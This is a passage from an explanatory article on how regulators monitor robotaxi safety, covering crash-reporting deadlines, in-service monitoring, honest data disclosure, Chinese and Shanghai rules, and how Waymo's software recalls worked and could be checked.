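Under the June 2025 version of NHTSA's crash-reporting order, a company has five days to report more serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, send someone to hospital or set off an airbag. Lesser crashes above a damage threshold go into a monthly report, due by the middle of the following month. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's fleet drives almost 3 million miles in five days and, at its average rate, has about two injury crashes. NHTSA may not learn of a minor crash on the first of a month until 45 days later, when the fleet has driven another 26 million miles. The company therefore has to spot a dangerous fault first, and the regulator can use the reports mainly to check whether it did.

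Crash reports also miss dangerous behaviour that happens not to cause a crash, such as a robotaxi driving past a stopped school bus. In Austin, the school district counted these incidents.

The UN rules are broader, requiring makers to monitor how their systems perform in service, investigate safety-relevant occurrences and report them to the authorities. These include failures to reach a mitigated risk condition when the car needed one. The draft guidance includes reporting templates and thresholds, according to GlobalAutoRegs. But a car can log only what it detects. If the software doesn't recognise a stopped school bus, it may log the drive as uneventful, so monitoring also needs evidence from outside the fleet, such as complaints, police reports and cameras on the buses.

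Monitoring also depends on companies reporting honestly. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA did not mention that its car had dragged the woman, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. An independent right to obtain the data is a better safeguard than a fine afterwards. In September 2026, China's highest court issued guidance that allows judges to order makers and operators to hand over true and complete driving data when it is needed to establish the cause of a crash (*Chinese Automated Driving Standards*).

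Some Chinese cities have set deadlines in minutes. Under Shanghai's measures of October 2026 for test and demonstration vehicles, a company must send staff to a stranded driverless car within 15 minutes and suspend operation immediately after certain serious crashes. Each car must have its own remote safety officer by default, but with approval one officer may watch up to three cars. Even at three cars per officer, a fleet of 4,000 would need more than 1,300 officers on duty at once. That level of staffing would have shortened the queue for help during San Francisco's power cut, but it would also remove much of the saving from having no driver.

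Companies should also learn from each other's findings. The UN working party has set up a task force on exchanging information about scenarios, which holds its first meeting on 17 December 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs). If one company discovers that its cars misread a flooded underpass, a shared description would let every other maker test for the problem before its own cars encounter one. Companies have a commercial reason to keep such findings to themselves, so a voluntary exchange may produce little information.

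### How a software recall works

A recall in the United States is a legal procedure for correcting a safety defect, and the cars do not necessarily have to come off the road. Once a maker decides a defect exists, it has five working days to notify NHTSA. It must describe the defect, the vehicles affected and the remedy, and later report how many vehicles have been fixed. A private owner may ignore a recall letter for years, but a robotaxi company can update all its cars within days because it owns them, and sometimes does so before it has filed the recall.

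Waymo updated its fleet before filing its first recall. In December 2023, one of its cars in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling at an odd angle. A few minutes later, a second Waymo hit the same pickup because both cars ran the same software, which wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. Waymo began updating its fleet nine days later, finished in mid-January, and filed the recall for 444 vehicles in February.

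That defect was narrow, and engineers could replay the scene until the software handled it correctly. Waymo's later recalls addressed broader failures involving school buses, floodwater and construction zones, and similar incidents followed each recall. The recalls may well have made each problem rarer, but a recall filing records only whether the cars received the remedy, not whether it worked.

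Regulators could use the earlier violation rate to check whether Waymo's update worked. The 19 school-bus violations in Austin came over about 14 weeks of school, or roughly 1.4 a week. If the amount of driving near buses stayed the same, two to three weeks without a violation would be good evidence that the update had helped at all. Showing that it had cut the rate by 90% would take about 22 weeks without one, more than half a school year. Simulation and staged tests with a real bus could shorten the wait.

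Type approval can delay software repairs. According to a document on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, retrained software counts as a new version of the system, which the maker must validate and have assessed again before releasing it in a controlled update. This protects the public from a hasty repair that breaks something else, but it may also leave a known fault on the road for longer, unless the authority limits where the cars may drive until the new version is ready.
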